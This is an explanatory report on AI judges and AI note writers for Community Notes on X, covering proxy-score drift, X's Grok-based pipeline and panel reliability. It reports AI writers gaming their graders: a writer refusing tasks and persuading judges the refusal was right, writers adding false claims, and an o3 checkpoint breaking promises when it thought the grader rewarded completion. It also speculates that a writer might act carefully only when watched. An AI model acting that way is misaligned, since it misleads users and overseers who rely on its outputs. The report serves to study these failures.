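In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether better judges prevent this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stood in for human raters, and smaller Qwen3 models were trained as judges to imitate its scores. On a fixed set of texts, one judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. But models trained to write for judges of this kind eventually received nearly the maximum score from them, while gpt-oss-120b rated the same models lower and lower. Larger judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

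A small Llama writer trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to refuse the task and to add text that convinced judges the refusal was correct. Liu and colleagues discovered this by reading the outputs, after a rise in gpt-oss-120b's scores had made these judges seem much better. The tactic worked on gpt-oss-120b even after the researchers rewrote the judge's prompt to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the trained writer to a Gemini baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. No human raters took part, but people would surely notice a refusal to write an essay they had requested.

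The early result with ordinary judges may be the more worrying one for a simulated jury. An operator who validates a jury on existing notes, as De and colleagues did, measures something like the agreement of 0.88. Liu and colleagues show that even an excellent figure from before training can be irrelevant afterwards, because the writer's output moves away from the kind of text the judge graded accurately.

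Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, found the same drift using real outcomes instead of a stand-in. Their writer model proposed changes to how developers train language models. Testing every proposal could have cost more than $16 million, so another model predicted the results from records of past experiments. When the predictor received no new records, its rankings of the proposals eventually became worse than random. The rankings stayed mostly reliable when the researchers regularly tested the highest-rated proposals and gave the predictor the results.

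The equivalent for consensus text would be to have people periodically rate the drafts the jury scores highest, then retrain the jury on those ratings. It makes sense to test these drafts because overestimating them does the most harm. But the human ratings would be part of the optimisation, so they couldn't also serve as a held-out audit.

### Training on simulated voters and customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the experiment closest to political text. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article, and El and Zou trained it on the one that most of the personas chose. In the version shown in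 the table, the models also learned to predict the personas' comments.

El and Zou then compared the trained writers with the originals on new material. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims, and human evaluators validated those checks.

| Task | Writer | Choices won against the untrained version | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
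| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the writers had instructions to stay truthful. The share of campaign statements with populist rhetoric also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Qwen's false social media posts rose by 189%, but from a low base, so the increase was about three percentage points. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more often, which shows that text can become more popular with a simulated audience without becoming less truthful.

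One of the false claims was very small. An article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained writer's post gave 80. Most simulated juries would miss such an error, because 80 sounds no more partisan or less polished than 78.

A message won by pleasing most of the personas in these audiences, whether or not those personas usually disagreed, so the audiences weren't bridging juries. This may explain why attacks on the other party succeeded in the election task. A bridging score would probably penalise such attacks, but not the wrong death toll.

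### Writers that learn to aim at the grader

In all these experiments, training could simply have reinforced habits that happened to score well. A capable writer might learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and supplying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends.

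Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model follows its grader or its developer by giving two copies of the model opposite beliefs about what each preferred. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy should keep the promise more often than the second if the model follows its developer, and less often if it follows the grader.

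They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader supposedly rewards task completion | Grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. As training went on, the models also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers on coding style. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and the versions they studied were not finished products.

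It is unknown whether a note writer would behave this way. If one did, replacing the jury during training might not help much, because the writer would adjust to its predictions of the new jury's ratings. The writer might also produce careful notes when it predicted that its sources would be checked and careless ones otherwise. A test would miss this difference if the writer identified it as a test.

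### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li and colleagues propose training a writing model on the intercept implied by predicted ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Developers usually train chatbots on the preferences of a fairly small group of paid raters, who choose between pairs of answers. This method would instead use ratings from the whole Community Notes population, and training would make drafts with a high expected intercept more likely.

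Li and colleagues predict the separate ratings first instead of predicting the final score directly, so an operator can inspect which users the reward model predicts will object. But the intercept is still a proxy score, and training puts it under the strongest kind of optimisation pressure.

They warn that a simple version would quickly settle on safe, bland text, which they call "optimally inoffensive". For example, suppose one draft about the hospital measure says that the merger would move the emergency department 35 miles away. The reward model predicts average ratings of 0.9 from the left and 0.7 from the right, because right-leaning raters have disliked similar warnings. A vaguer draft says only that the measure merges two districts and closes no hospital, and its predicted ratings are 0.85 from both sides. With μ = 0.2, the expected intercepts are 0.60 for the first draft and 0.65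 for the second. Training would favour the vaguer draft and, over thousands of posts, teach the writer to leave out whatever might bother somebody.

Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style, or that explore a different angle or line of research, with human-written notes as examples. In the hospital case, a bonus of 0.1 for the unusual information would lift the first draft to 0.70. Lin and colleagues train with a similar bonus. When the writer produces several proposals for one task, those that take a less common approach score higher, and repeats rank below every valid new idea. But a novelty bonus doesn't depend on accuracy, so an invented detail about the emergency department would receive the same bonus as the true one.

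Notes could also turn out bland if training narrowed the model's taste as a grader along with its style as a writer. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found little sign of this. Training made the writer's stories more predictable, but the trained judges' preference for predictable stories grew by less than one percentage point. The study always compared stories from different stages of training, so other differences between the stages could have hidden an effect. For now, the incentive to avoid objections seems the more likely cause of bland notes.

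X now uses a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data, though human raters still decide which of its notes appear.

### Text that people like but that is false

Human ratings are a good defence against text that pleases only the model. People would reject Liu and colleagues' refusals at once, and the annotators in the essay experiment noticed that the later drafts were no better. But more human ratings don't solve the problem of false text that people like.

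El and Zou found that some of their trained writers' appeal to simulated customers carried over to people. They showed participants pairs of sales pitches from the Llama writer, one from before training and one from after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. Participants chose the trained writer's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate among the simulated customers. Only about 2.6% of the trained writer's pitches were misleading, so false claims can't account for most of this preference. But the human choices didn't protect against false claims either. One trained writer's pitch praised the soft silicone of a watch case whose description never mentioned silicone, and a reader couldn't have told from the pitch alone that this detail was made up.

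Li and colleagues have the same concern about notes. Helpfulness ratings don't track accuracy perfectly, so a writer trained to maximise them may become very good at writing notes that sound neutral and well supported but are wrong. The researchers expect the danger to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim.

The same arithmetic of selection applies when people are the graders. Suppose that human approval of a note is the sum of its accuracy and its persuasiveness, which vary equally and independently. Even if the jury predicted people's approval perfectly, the best of 100 drafts would have an approval of 3.55, of which only 1.77 came from accuracy. Selection would still improve accuracy in this case. But if invented details make notes more persuasive, the two are no longer independent, and selecting for approval can make notes less accurate.

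Bridging doesn't filter out an invented figure that both sides accept. To catch the figure, someone has to compare the text with its sources, which is more work than rating the text. Li and colleagues suggest helping raters with two models, one that attacks a note's sources and logic and one that defends them, while people judge the exchange. They acknowledge that these assistants could make the same errors as the writer.

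## What have human raters on X made of notes written and screened by Grok?

X's Grok-based system, the Community Writer, submits notes, but people still decide which of them readers see. In June 2026 it submitted notes on about 40,000 posts, and about one in eleven of those notes reached Helpful status. Many of the others never received enough ratings for a decision.

Most of what outsiders know about the Community Writer comes from Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that develops Grok. They have an interest in the result, but they released the program's code, and the notes and ratings are public. Their figures cover 2 to 29 June 2026, when they kept the models and settings unchanged.

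### The rules for AI writers

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI writers through the AI Note Writer API, an interface that lets programs request posts, submit notes and look up the ratings. A new writer starts with practice notes that nobody rates. It can move on only if its latest 50 notes pass three automatic checks. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and enough must score well with a model called ClaimOpinion.

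ClaimOpinion is a small text classifier that X trained to predict the tags and statuses that notes receive. It estimates whether a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. It doesn't search for evidence, so a neutral note with a wrong figure could score well. At least 30% of the practice notes must score above the bottom fifth of published notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

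A writer's daily quota then depends on its hit rate, which is the number of Helpful notes minus the number of Not Helpful ones, divided by the total. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and 20% allows 500. Notes without a status count against the writer only if they have at least ten ratings. Operators therefore have a reason to hold back a note that might divide raters, even if it is accurate.

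X sorts posts for the writers into four feeds by how many users have asked for a note. The smallest contains about 430 posts a day that several people have flagged. The largest contains about 24,000, including posts where a single user has asked Grok whether the claim is true.

### From a post to a proposed note

The Community Writer first selects posts using a small neural network, the Notable Post Model, which estimates whether a post will get a Helpful note from anyone, based on its text, its author and how users have reacted. On the largest feed, the model passed only 17% of posts.

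Two models then research each remaining post on the web and on X. Grok 4.20 works from a long prompt describing a good note. CN Grok is the version with extra training on Community Notes data, similar in aim to reinforcement learning from community feedback. Either model can decline to write. Otherwise, ClaimOpinion picks the best of each model's drafts. The drafts then go through a series of filters that Miller and colleagues call rejectors:

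- The Helpfulness Rejector is another customised Grok model. It can search the web, and it predicts whether the note will become Helpful. The Community Writer samples its answer five times and applies a stricter threshold to posts with less user demand.
- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with 100 recent Helpful notes and 100 recent failures. Its prompt permits a rejection only if the draft matches a specific pattern in the failures.
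- The Screenshot Rejector checks posts that contain images or video. If a note claims that a photo is old, for example, the linked source must show exactly the same photo.
- The Revision Rejector applies when the Community Writer has already submitted a note on the post. It checks whether the new version adds something important or makes the note more accurate or concise.

If drafts from both models pass, the Community Writer submits CN Grok's, and also submits Grok 4.20's in a random 10% of cases. Raters see a label identifying the note as AI-generated. The Deletion Model then checks the ratings every 60 seconds and can withdraw a note after as few as three. It is a simple statistical model that uses separate counts for left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters.

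| Step | Human data | Use of the Community Writer's own past notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notable Post Model chooses posts | Requests, reactions and past note statuses | Yes, their outcomes |
| Grok 4.20 writes | Public posts on X | None described |
| CN Grok writes | What people found helpful; links that users suggest | Possibly in training |
| ClaimOpinion picks a draft | Past tags and statuses | Possibly in training |
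| Helpfulness Rejector | Past Community Notes data | Possibly in training |
| Recent Context Rejector | Outcomes of 200 notes | Yes, all 200 |
| Screenshot Rejector | None | None |
| Revision Rejector | None | Yes, the earlier note on the post |
| Deletion Model | Ratings of the new note | Possibly in training |

Only in the last row do people judge the new note itself. Up to that point the process is a closed loop.

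The Recent Context Rejector relies on the Community Writer's own notes because X publishes note statuses with a 48-hour delay. This helps it avoid repeating a recent mistake, but it could also lead it to block good drafts. Suppose the first three people to rate a note about the hospital merger dislike it, and the Deletion Model withdraws it. Because the note now counts as a failure, the Recent Context Rejector might block a better draft on the same subject. Nobody would rate that draft, so no new rating could correct the mistake. The error may not last long, since the examples change quickly. At June's rate, the 100 Helpful notes cover less than a day.

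The Notable Post Model may have a slower version of this problem. It learns from posts that received Helpful notes, and the Community Writer now produces more than half of those notes. If the Community Writer skips a type of post, the model can learn that such posts merit notes only when another writer's notes on them are rated Helpful.

### What happened to the notes in June

The Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes on X and 52% of those with Helpful status, but its notes received only 22% of the ratings. On average, its notes therefore received about 40% as many ratings as other notes, but were about 1.6 times as likely to become Helpful. Early deletion is probably one reason they received fewer ratings, because a deleted note stops collecting them.

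The table shows how many posts reached each stage. A post can appear in more than one row if the Community Writer processed it again.

| Feed | Posts with a draft | With a submitted note | With a Helpful note | Helpful share of submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 | 10.5% |
| Large | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 | 7.9% |
| XL | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 | 9.6% |
| XXL | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 | 10.5% |
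| Second attempts and revisions | 44,346 | 2,480 | 136 | 5.5% |

On the largest feed, the filters held back the drafts for 88% of posts. This makes Grok's screening much stricter than GPT-4o-mini's in Supernotes, but a strict grader can still miss faults it shares with the writer.

Notes passed the automated filters and were submitted on 8,981 posts, but only 946 of those posts got a Helpful note, even though CN Grok, ClaimOpinion and the Helpfulness Rejector had all learned from data on what people find helpful. If X had published everything that passed the filters, readers would have seen notes on more than nine times as many posts, mostly without evidence that people on both sides approved. Even a grader trained on a huge record of human ratings is therefore a poor substitute for the ratings themselves.

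People did not reject all of the other 90%. A note effectively needs ten ratings to become Helpful, and 54% of all undecided notes on X had fewer. The statuses date from 30 June, so notes from the few days before had little time to collect ratings. Some of the rest did receive bad ratings, and the Deletion Model withdrew others because it predicted they would fail.

Laprevotte estimates how many undecided notes on X need only more ratings to pass. Of about 530,000 that met every condition of the main algorithm except the intercept threshold, 34% would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they had. But 44% of the older notes in this group received no ratings from established contributors after the first day.

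Laprevotte also proposes an alternative publication rule, which compares a note's ratings with those of notes X has already published. He tested the notes this rule would add using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. When he applied the rule only after X had finalised a note's status, 91.0% of the ratings for the added notes were "helpful", compared with 90.8% for notes that X published. These figures cover notes by all writers, but they show that a note X leaves undecided can be as good as one it publishes.

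### How left- and right-leaning raters responded

Miller and colleagues don't report how each side rated Grok's notes. The closest evidence is in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, which describes an independent AI note writer that Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker ran on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, GPT-5-mini wrote the notes, and ClaimOpinion helped filter them, so the study tests AI notes in general, not Grok as a writer. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

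| Raters | "Helpful" ratings for AI notes | "Helpful" ratings for human notes | Estimated AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 0.012 |

The percentages are averages per note. The last column, on a 0-to-1 scale, comes from a regression on individual ratings that accounts for differences between notes and between raters. All three groups preferred the AI notes on average, though the right-leaning group only slightly.

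The advantage also shrinks towards the political extremes. In the version of the regression that uses each rater's factor f, it is

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

This gives 0.104 for a rater in the centre, about 0.10 at f = −0.5 and only 0.01 at f = +0.5. At f = +1 it is −0.17, so these raters would prefer the human notes, but the values at the extremes depend heavily on choosing a quadratic curve.

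If the two sides are equal in number, the AI notes' gains of 0.095 on the left and 0.012 on the right would raise their bridging score, the intercept, by only the average of the two, about 0.05. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. People who rated both kinds of note on a post gave them the same rating in 71% of pairs and rated the AI note higher in 54% of the rest.

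Despite their better ratings, only 13% of the AI notes became Helpful, compared with 18% of the human notes. Timing seems to be the main reason. AI writers could see a post only after users had flagged it, and their notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. Among notes with at least 50 ratings, 29.4% of AI notes and 28.8% of human notes became Helpful.

That comparison also helps interpret the Community Writer's 10.5%. Among the independent writer's notes with 50 or more ratings, about 70% did not become Helpful, though fewer than 1% received Not Helpful status. Posts that attract so many ratings may be unusually contentious, but a shortage of ratings is not the only obstacle to reaching Helpful status.

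### Success among decided notes

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports much more favorable results for 31,464 notes written by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. Of these notes, 18.0% became Helpful, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes with a final rating of Helpful or Not Helpful, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes were rated Helpful.

The 88.8% success rate leaves out the 71.5% of AI notes that were still undecided. R Street explains that these include notes with plenty of ratings but support mainly from one side, which the algorithm holds back without marking them Not Helpful. By R Street's count, 7,040 of the undecided notes only needed more ratings. The algorithm had held back the other 15,500 or so, roughly half of all the AI notes, as too polarising. The success rate therefore excludes the notes that failed at bridging. Deletion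 can inflate it further, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the Community Writer has fewer Not Helpful notes partly because it deletes many before they reach that status.

R Street projects that about 6,200 of the 7,040 notes would become Helpful if enough people rated them. This is probably far too optimistic, because only 29% of the AI notes with at least 50 ratings in Li and Bakker's study became Helpful. A note with few ratings may still divide people once more of them rate it.

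R Street suggests relieving the shortage of ratings by adding AI raters that represent different political views, with their ratings counting for less than people's. These raters could help decide which notes to show people first. But if their ratings entered the bridging score, the score would no longer be a purely human check on the writer. The June figures give little reason to treat a model's approval as a human vote.

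### What raters object to

The complaint that most distinguishes AI notes from human ones is that the note wasn't needed. In R Street's data, raters gave this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings of AI notes and 42.4% of those of human notes. One AI note, for example, correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. Li and Bakker found the same weakness in notes by GPT-5-mini. Another independent AI writer, which nathanpmyoung describes in *World's First AI Community Note*, used Perplexity for research and Claude Sonnet 4 for writing. According to R Street, its developer added a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric because the first version produced too many poor notes. Models from several developers seem to have trouble judging when a correction isn't needed.

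Raters liked the sources and tone of Li and Bakker's AI notes, but were no more satisfied with their completeness or accuracy than with those of human notes. Among ratings that were not fully favourable, people marked AI notes as missing key points 38% of the time and human notes 39% of the time. They marked AI notes as incorrect 24% of the time and human notes 23% of the time. Selecting notes for the qualities that ClaimOpinion rewards would probably improve tone more than accuracy.

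Human raters catch some factual errors. In CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), the journalist C.J. Robinson describes AI notes that assumed Donald Trump was no longer president, which raters kept off the site. Raters also did not approve an AI note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. But contributors could already see the proposed note, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz used them as the basis for a post that has since disappeared. Voting on publication can't prevent this kind of harm, because raters must see a note before they can reject it.

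Another experiment on X, Collaborative Notes, lets people correct Grok's drafts as well as rate them. Grok writes a draft that has to pass automatic quality checks, then revises it in response to contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. On average, both the final version and the best version had higher intercepts than the first. Revisions that acted on a challenge to the draft's main claim were associated with an intercept gain of 0.085. This suggests that people found important faults the automatic checks had missed, although other changes between versions could have contributed to the gain.

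Only 1.8% of the collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. The median collaborative note had five raters, even counting everyone who rated any version, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. The low rate may have as much to do with having so few raters as with Grok's writing. Each revision also counts as a new note, and fewer than half of the people who rated the first version rated the second.

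### Who runs the writers

Within a year, AI accounts were writing much of Community Notes, and it emerged only later that X itself ran most of the important ones. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that one account had published 1,143 notes between the start of September and mid-November 2025, more than any other contributor. CJR estimated at about the same time that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. By early May 2026, Indicator reported, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of them, and it believed that a small group of hobbyists and researchers was responsible. R Street also attributed the most productive writers to small operators, often individuals.

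Miller and colleagues' paper and code changed this picture. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that the Community Writer runs six accounts, which wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all Helpful notes in September. Counting deleted notes, about 9% of its notes become Helpful, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific human ones. DiResta argues that X's real advantages are access and scale, because an outsider would have to pay to use Grok or search X in the same way. Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer follows the same rules as every other AI writer. Both can be right, because writers under the same rules can still face different costs.

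The concentration matters because a blind spot in one pipeline can now affect a large share of the notes people see. Human raters can reject a bad note from Grok, but someone else has to write any good note that Grok doesn't. Many people do, and in June 30% of posts with a Helpful note had no AI proposal.

### Accurate notes that win no consensus

A note can be correct without reaching consensus. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election, based on screenshots of the Associated Press website taken while it was updating its figures. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. Both people and AI writers submitted notes, but none became Helpful.

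Such cases affect what the Community Writer learns, because its models count Helpful status as success and an accurate note that splits the raters as a failure, much like a bad note. The Notable Post Model would also tend to select fewer posts about disputed elections if notes on similar posts had rarely become Helpful. This would raise the Helpful rate and save raters' time, but some of the most contested falsehoods would not get even a proposed correction.

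### Drafts that nobody rates

People can write notes on posts that the Notable Post Model skips, which makes it possible to check some of its mistakes. The largest feed covered 73.4% of posts with a Helpful human note before the model filtered it, and 55.8% afterwards. The model therefore dropped about a quarter of the posts in that feed on which people did reach agreement, though some may have had another chance in a smaller feed.

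The rejectors can't be checked in a comparable way because nobody rates the drafts they discard. On the largest feed, 67,806 posts had a draft but no submitted note. The table shows how many Helpful notes the rejectors would have blocked under three assumptions about what share of those posts would have gained one if people had rated the drafts under the same conditions as the submitted notes.

| Assumed success rate of discarded drafts | Helpful notes lost | Share of all potential Helpful notes that got through |
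|---|---|---|
| 1% | 678 | 58% |
| 5% | 3,390 | 22% |
| 10.5% | 7,142 | 12% |

If raters would have found 1% of the rejected drafts Helpful, the rejectors would usefully save raters' time. At 10.5%, they would do no better than picking posts at random. The published results, 946 Helpful notes from 8,981 posts, would be the same whatever the rate. In practice, submitting every draft would spread the available ratings more thinly, so fewer notes would receive ten.

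The rejected drafts may also differ in kind from the ones that pass. For example, if the Helpfulness Rejector undervalues notes with local sources, those notes will be missing from the ratings, and later training on the ratings can't correct the error. Sending out Grok 4.20's note alongside CN Grok's in a random 10% of cases doesn't help, because both notes must already have passed the rejectors. Only human ratings of randomly chosen rejected drafts would show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

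## Do raters from other model families make the check independent?

Raters from other model families make the check only partly independent. They give the writer's text less undeserved credit, but they make many of the same mistakes, so a panel of nine or ten may be little more informative than two independent raters.

### The case for mixing families

Adding graders from other model families dilutes favouritism. In the earlier example, Draft A should have received a bridging score of 0.38, but a grader from the same family as its writer gave it 0.44. If the operator averages that score with those of three graders from other families, which add no bonus, the extra 0.06 shrinks to 0.015 and Draft A scores 0.395, below the threshold of 0.40. Leaving the writer's family off the panel removes the bonus.

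A panel's make-up can change which contestant wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel balanced across four model families with panels in which one grader shared a family with one of the two contestants. The outcome differed in 18.5% of comparisons. But balancing a panel doesn't remove a bias that all the families share, such as the general preference for model-written text in Żatuchin's reanalysis.

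A model from another family may also have been trained on facts missing from the writer's training data. In the early-voting example, more recent training data might include the legislature's change from 10 days to 12. Whether this helps depends on how the operator combines the ratings. If one grader in nine rates the note 0 because of the outdated figure and the other eight rate it 1, the average is still 0.89.

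### The effective number of raters

The formula that Kohli used to value nine judges at about 2.2 votes follows from the arithmetic of averages. Suppose that each rater's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The average of n raters' errors then has variance

σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent raters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

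m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Correlation ρ | 2 raters are worth | 10 raters are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

At ρ = 0.6, using a thousand raters instead of ten adds about a tenth of a vote. Reducing the correlation helps far more. Kohli calculates that halving it from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the value of the nine judges from 2.2 votes to 3.5.

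A high effective number of raters doesn't make a panel accurate. Ten raters who graded by flipping coins would count as ten independent raters. The formula also misses any error that is the same for every text, because a correlation only measures whether errors rise and fall together from text to text. If ten graders all overrate model-written notes by 0.1 and otherwise err independently, a test on such notes will count them as ten raters, but their average will still be 0.1 too high.

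The formula also leaves out the model that wrote the draft. Kohli's items came from existing datasets, and graders' errors may well be more correlated on faults that a model left in its own draft.

### How mixed panels have performed

A 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues popularized the idea. Kohli reports that it found, on six datasets, that a panel of smaller models from different developers did better than a single large judge. Kohli points out that the comparison was with the average judge. A panel can beat the average judge simply by smoothing out individual quirks, so Kohli compared a nine-judge panel with its best member. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people in the first three tasks and a fixed answer key in the last.

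| Task | Effective number of raters | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task with other sentences | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which of two explanations fits better? | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better? | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

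The panel beat its best member only once, by a margin well within chance. An operator can't use the best judge instead, because identifying it requires the human answers. Weighting the judges by their accuracy or combining their votes with a standard statistical method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and that predicted for independent judges. Groups of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters on the first three tasks, about twice as many as the models. People's errors are also correlated, but much less than the models'.

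Using raters from different families made the check only slightly more independent. On the first task, the errors of two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers. By the formula, a same-family pair is worth 1.39 independent raters and a mixed pair 1.44. This difference is imprecise because only two pairs in the panel shared a developer. It was about twice as large on the chatbot task. But the three most correlated pairs were all mixed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt barely changed the average correlation, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

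A panel at Amazon did better on an easier task. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models from different families, each with three prompts, to check whether product descriptions supported particular claims, such as that a laptop stand is silver. The errors of these 21 judges had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. No single judge beat the majority vote. With only three votes, three families with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

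The full panel agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time, but this figure is partly circular. Experts decided only the 11.1% of cases where the panel disagreed with the program that generated the labels. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the rest automatically and counted the panel as correct. An expert then checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. Correcting for such errors would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%.

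The findings are less favourable for judges that score text against a rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested juries that used the median of three or four judges' scores on seven sets of material. No jury reliably beat its most accurate member on any of the seven. The study also examined 83 cases in which a decision model, which is not a language model, was confident but wrong. The median of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. These cases were hand-picked, so the rate for ordinary errors is probably lower, but here even a quite different type of model didn't provide an independent check.

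A perfectly balanced panel can also have low agreement with people. On the 266 comparisons where two human annotators agreed, the four-family panel of Awuni and colleagues matched their verdict 57.1% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched 42.1%. One reason may be that the families share a bias toward the answer shown first, which their graders chose 77.8% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders cancels this bias, but adding another family that shares it would not.

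### Disagreement as a warning

A mixed panel may be more useful for finding doubtful cases than for deciding them. In Kohli's first task, the majority was wrong on 280 of 1,000 items, and at least one judge disagreed with the others on 251 of those. If the operator had sent every disagreement to human reviewers, only 29 errors would have gone unreviewed. But the judges also disagreed on 430 items that the majority got right, so the reviewers would have had to read 681 items. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on, so an ordinary batch of notes might produce fewer disagreements.

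The 29 remaining errors are 9.1% of the items on which the panel was unanimous. Scarinci and colleagues found no errors among 100 unanimous labels, though with a sample that small the true rate could be as high as 3%. Their judges had all the relevant text, whereas the hospital note was misleading because of a fact that was in neither the note nor its source. All nine graders could approve that note without the operator getting any warning.

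### A Claude model grades Claude and its rivals

Anthropic's political even-handedness test raises the same problem of a company's model grading the company's own work, although it doesn't measure agreement across groups. Anthropic published figures on how well other graders agreed with the main one.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as one argument for Democratic healthcare policy and one for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the responses to each pair. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader could choose the first response, the second, or "similarly helpful", and a pair counted as even-handed if "similarly helpful" had a probability above 0.5.

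Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude grader didn't rank its own family first, but bias may still have raised Claude's scores. The comparison was also uneven because the Claude models ran with a system prompt (standing instructions) that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

To check the grader, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade responses to 250 of the prompts.

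| Graders | Raw agreement on even-handedness | Cohen's kappa | Correlation of the models' overall scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | 94% | 0.76 | above 0.99 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 92% | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| People with one another, in a similar test | 85% | – | – |

Judged by raw agreement, changing the family made almost no difference. But raw agreement is misleading when most pairs get the same verdict. Suppose that two graders each call 90 of 100 pairs even-handed, with no relation between their choices. By chance, they will both say yes to about 81 pairs and no to 1, so they agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

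κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they actually agree on 92%, κ is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.56, almost the same as the figure for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Each grader in this example finds ten biased pairs, but only six are the same. The graders therefore agree less on which pairs are biased, the verdicts that matter most in a test for bias, than on which are unbiased.

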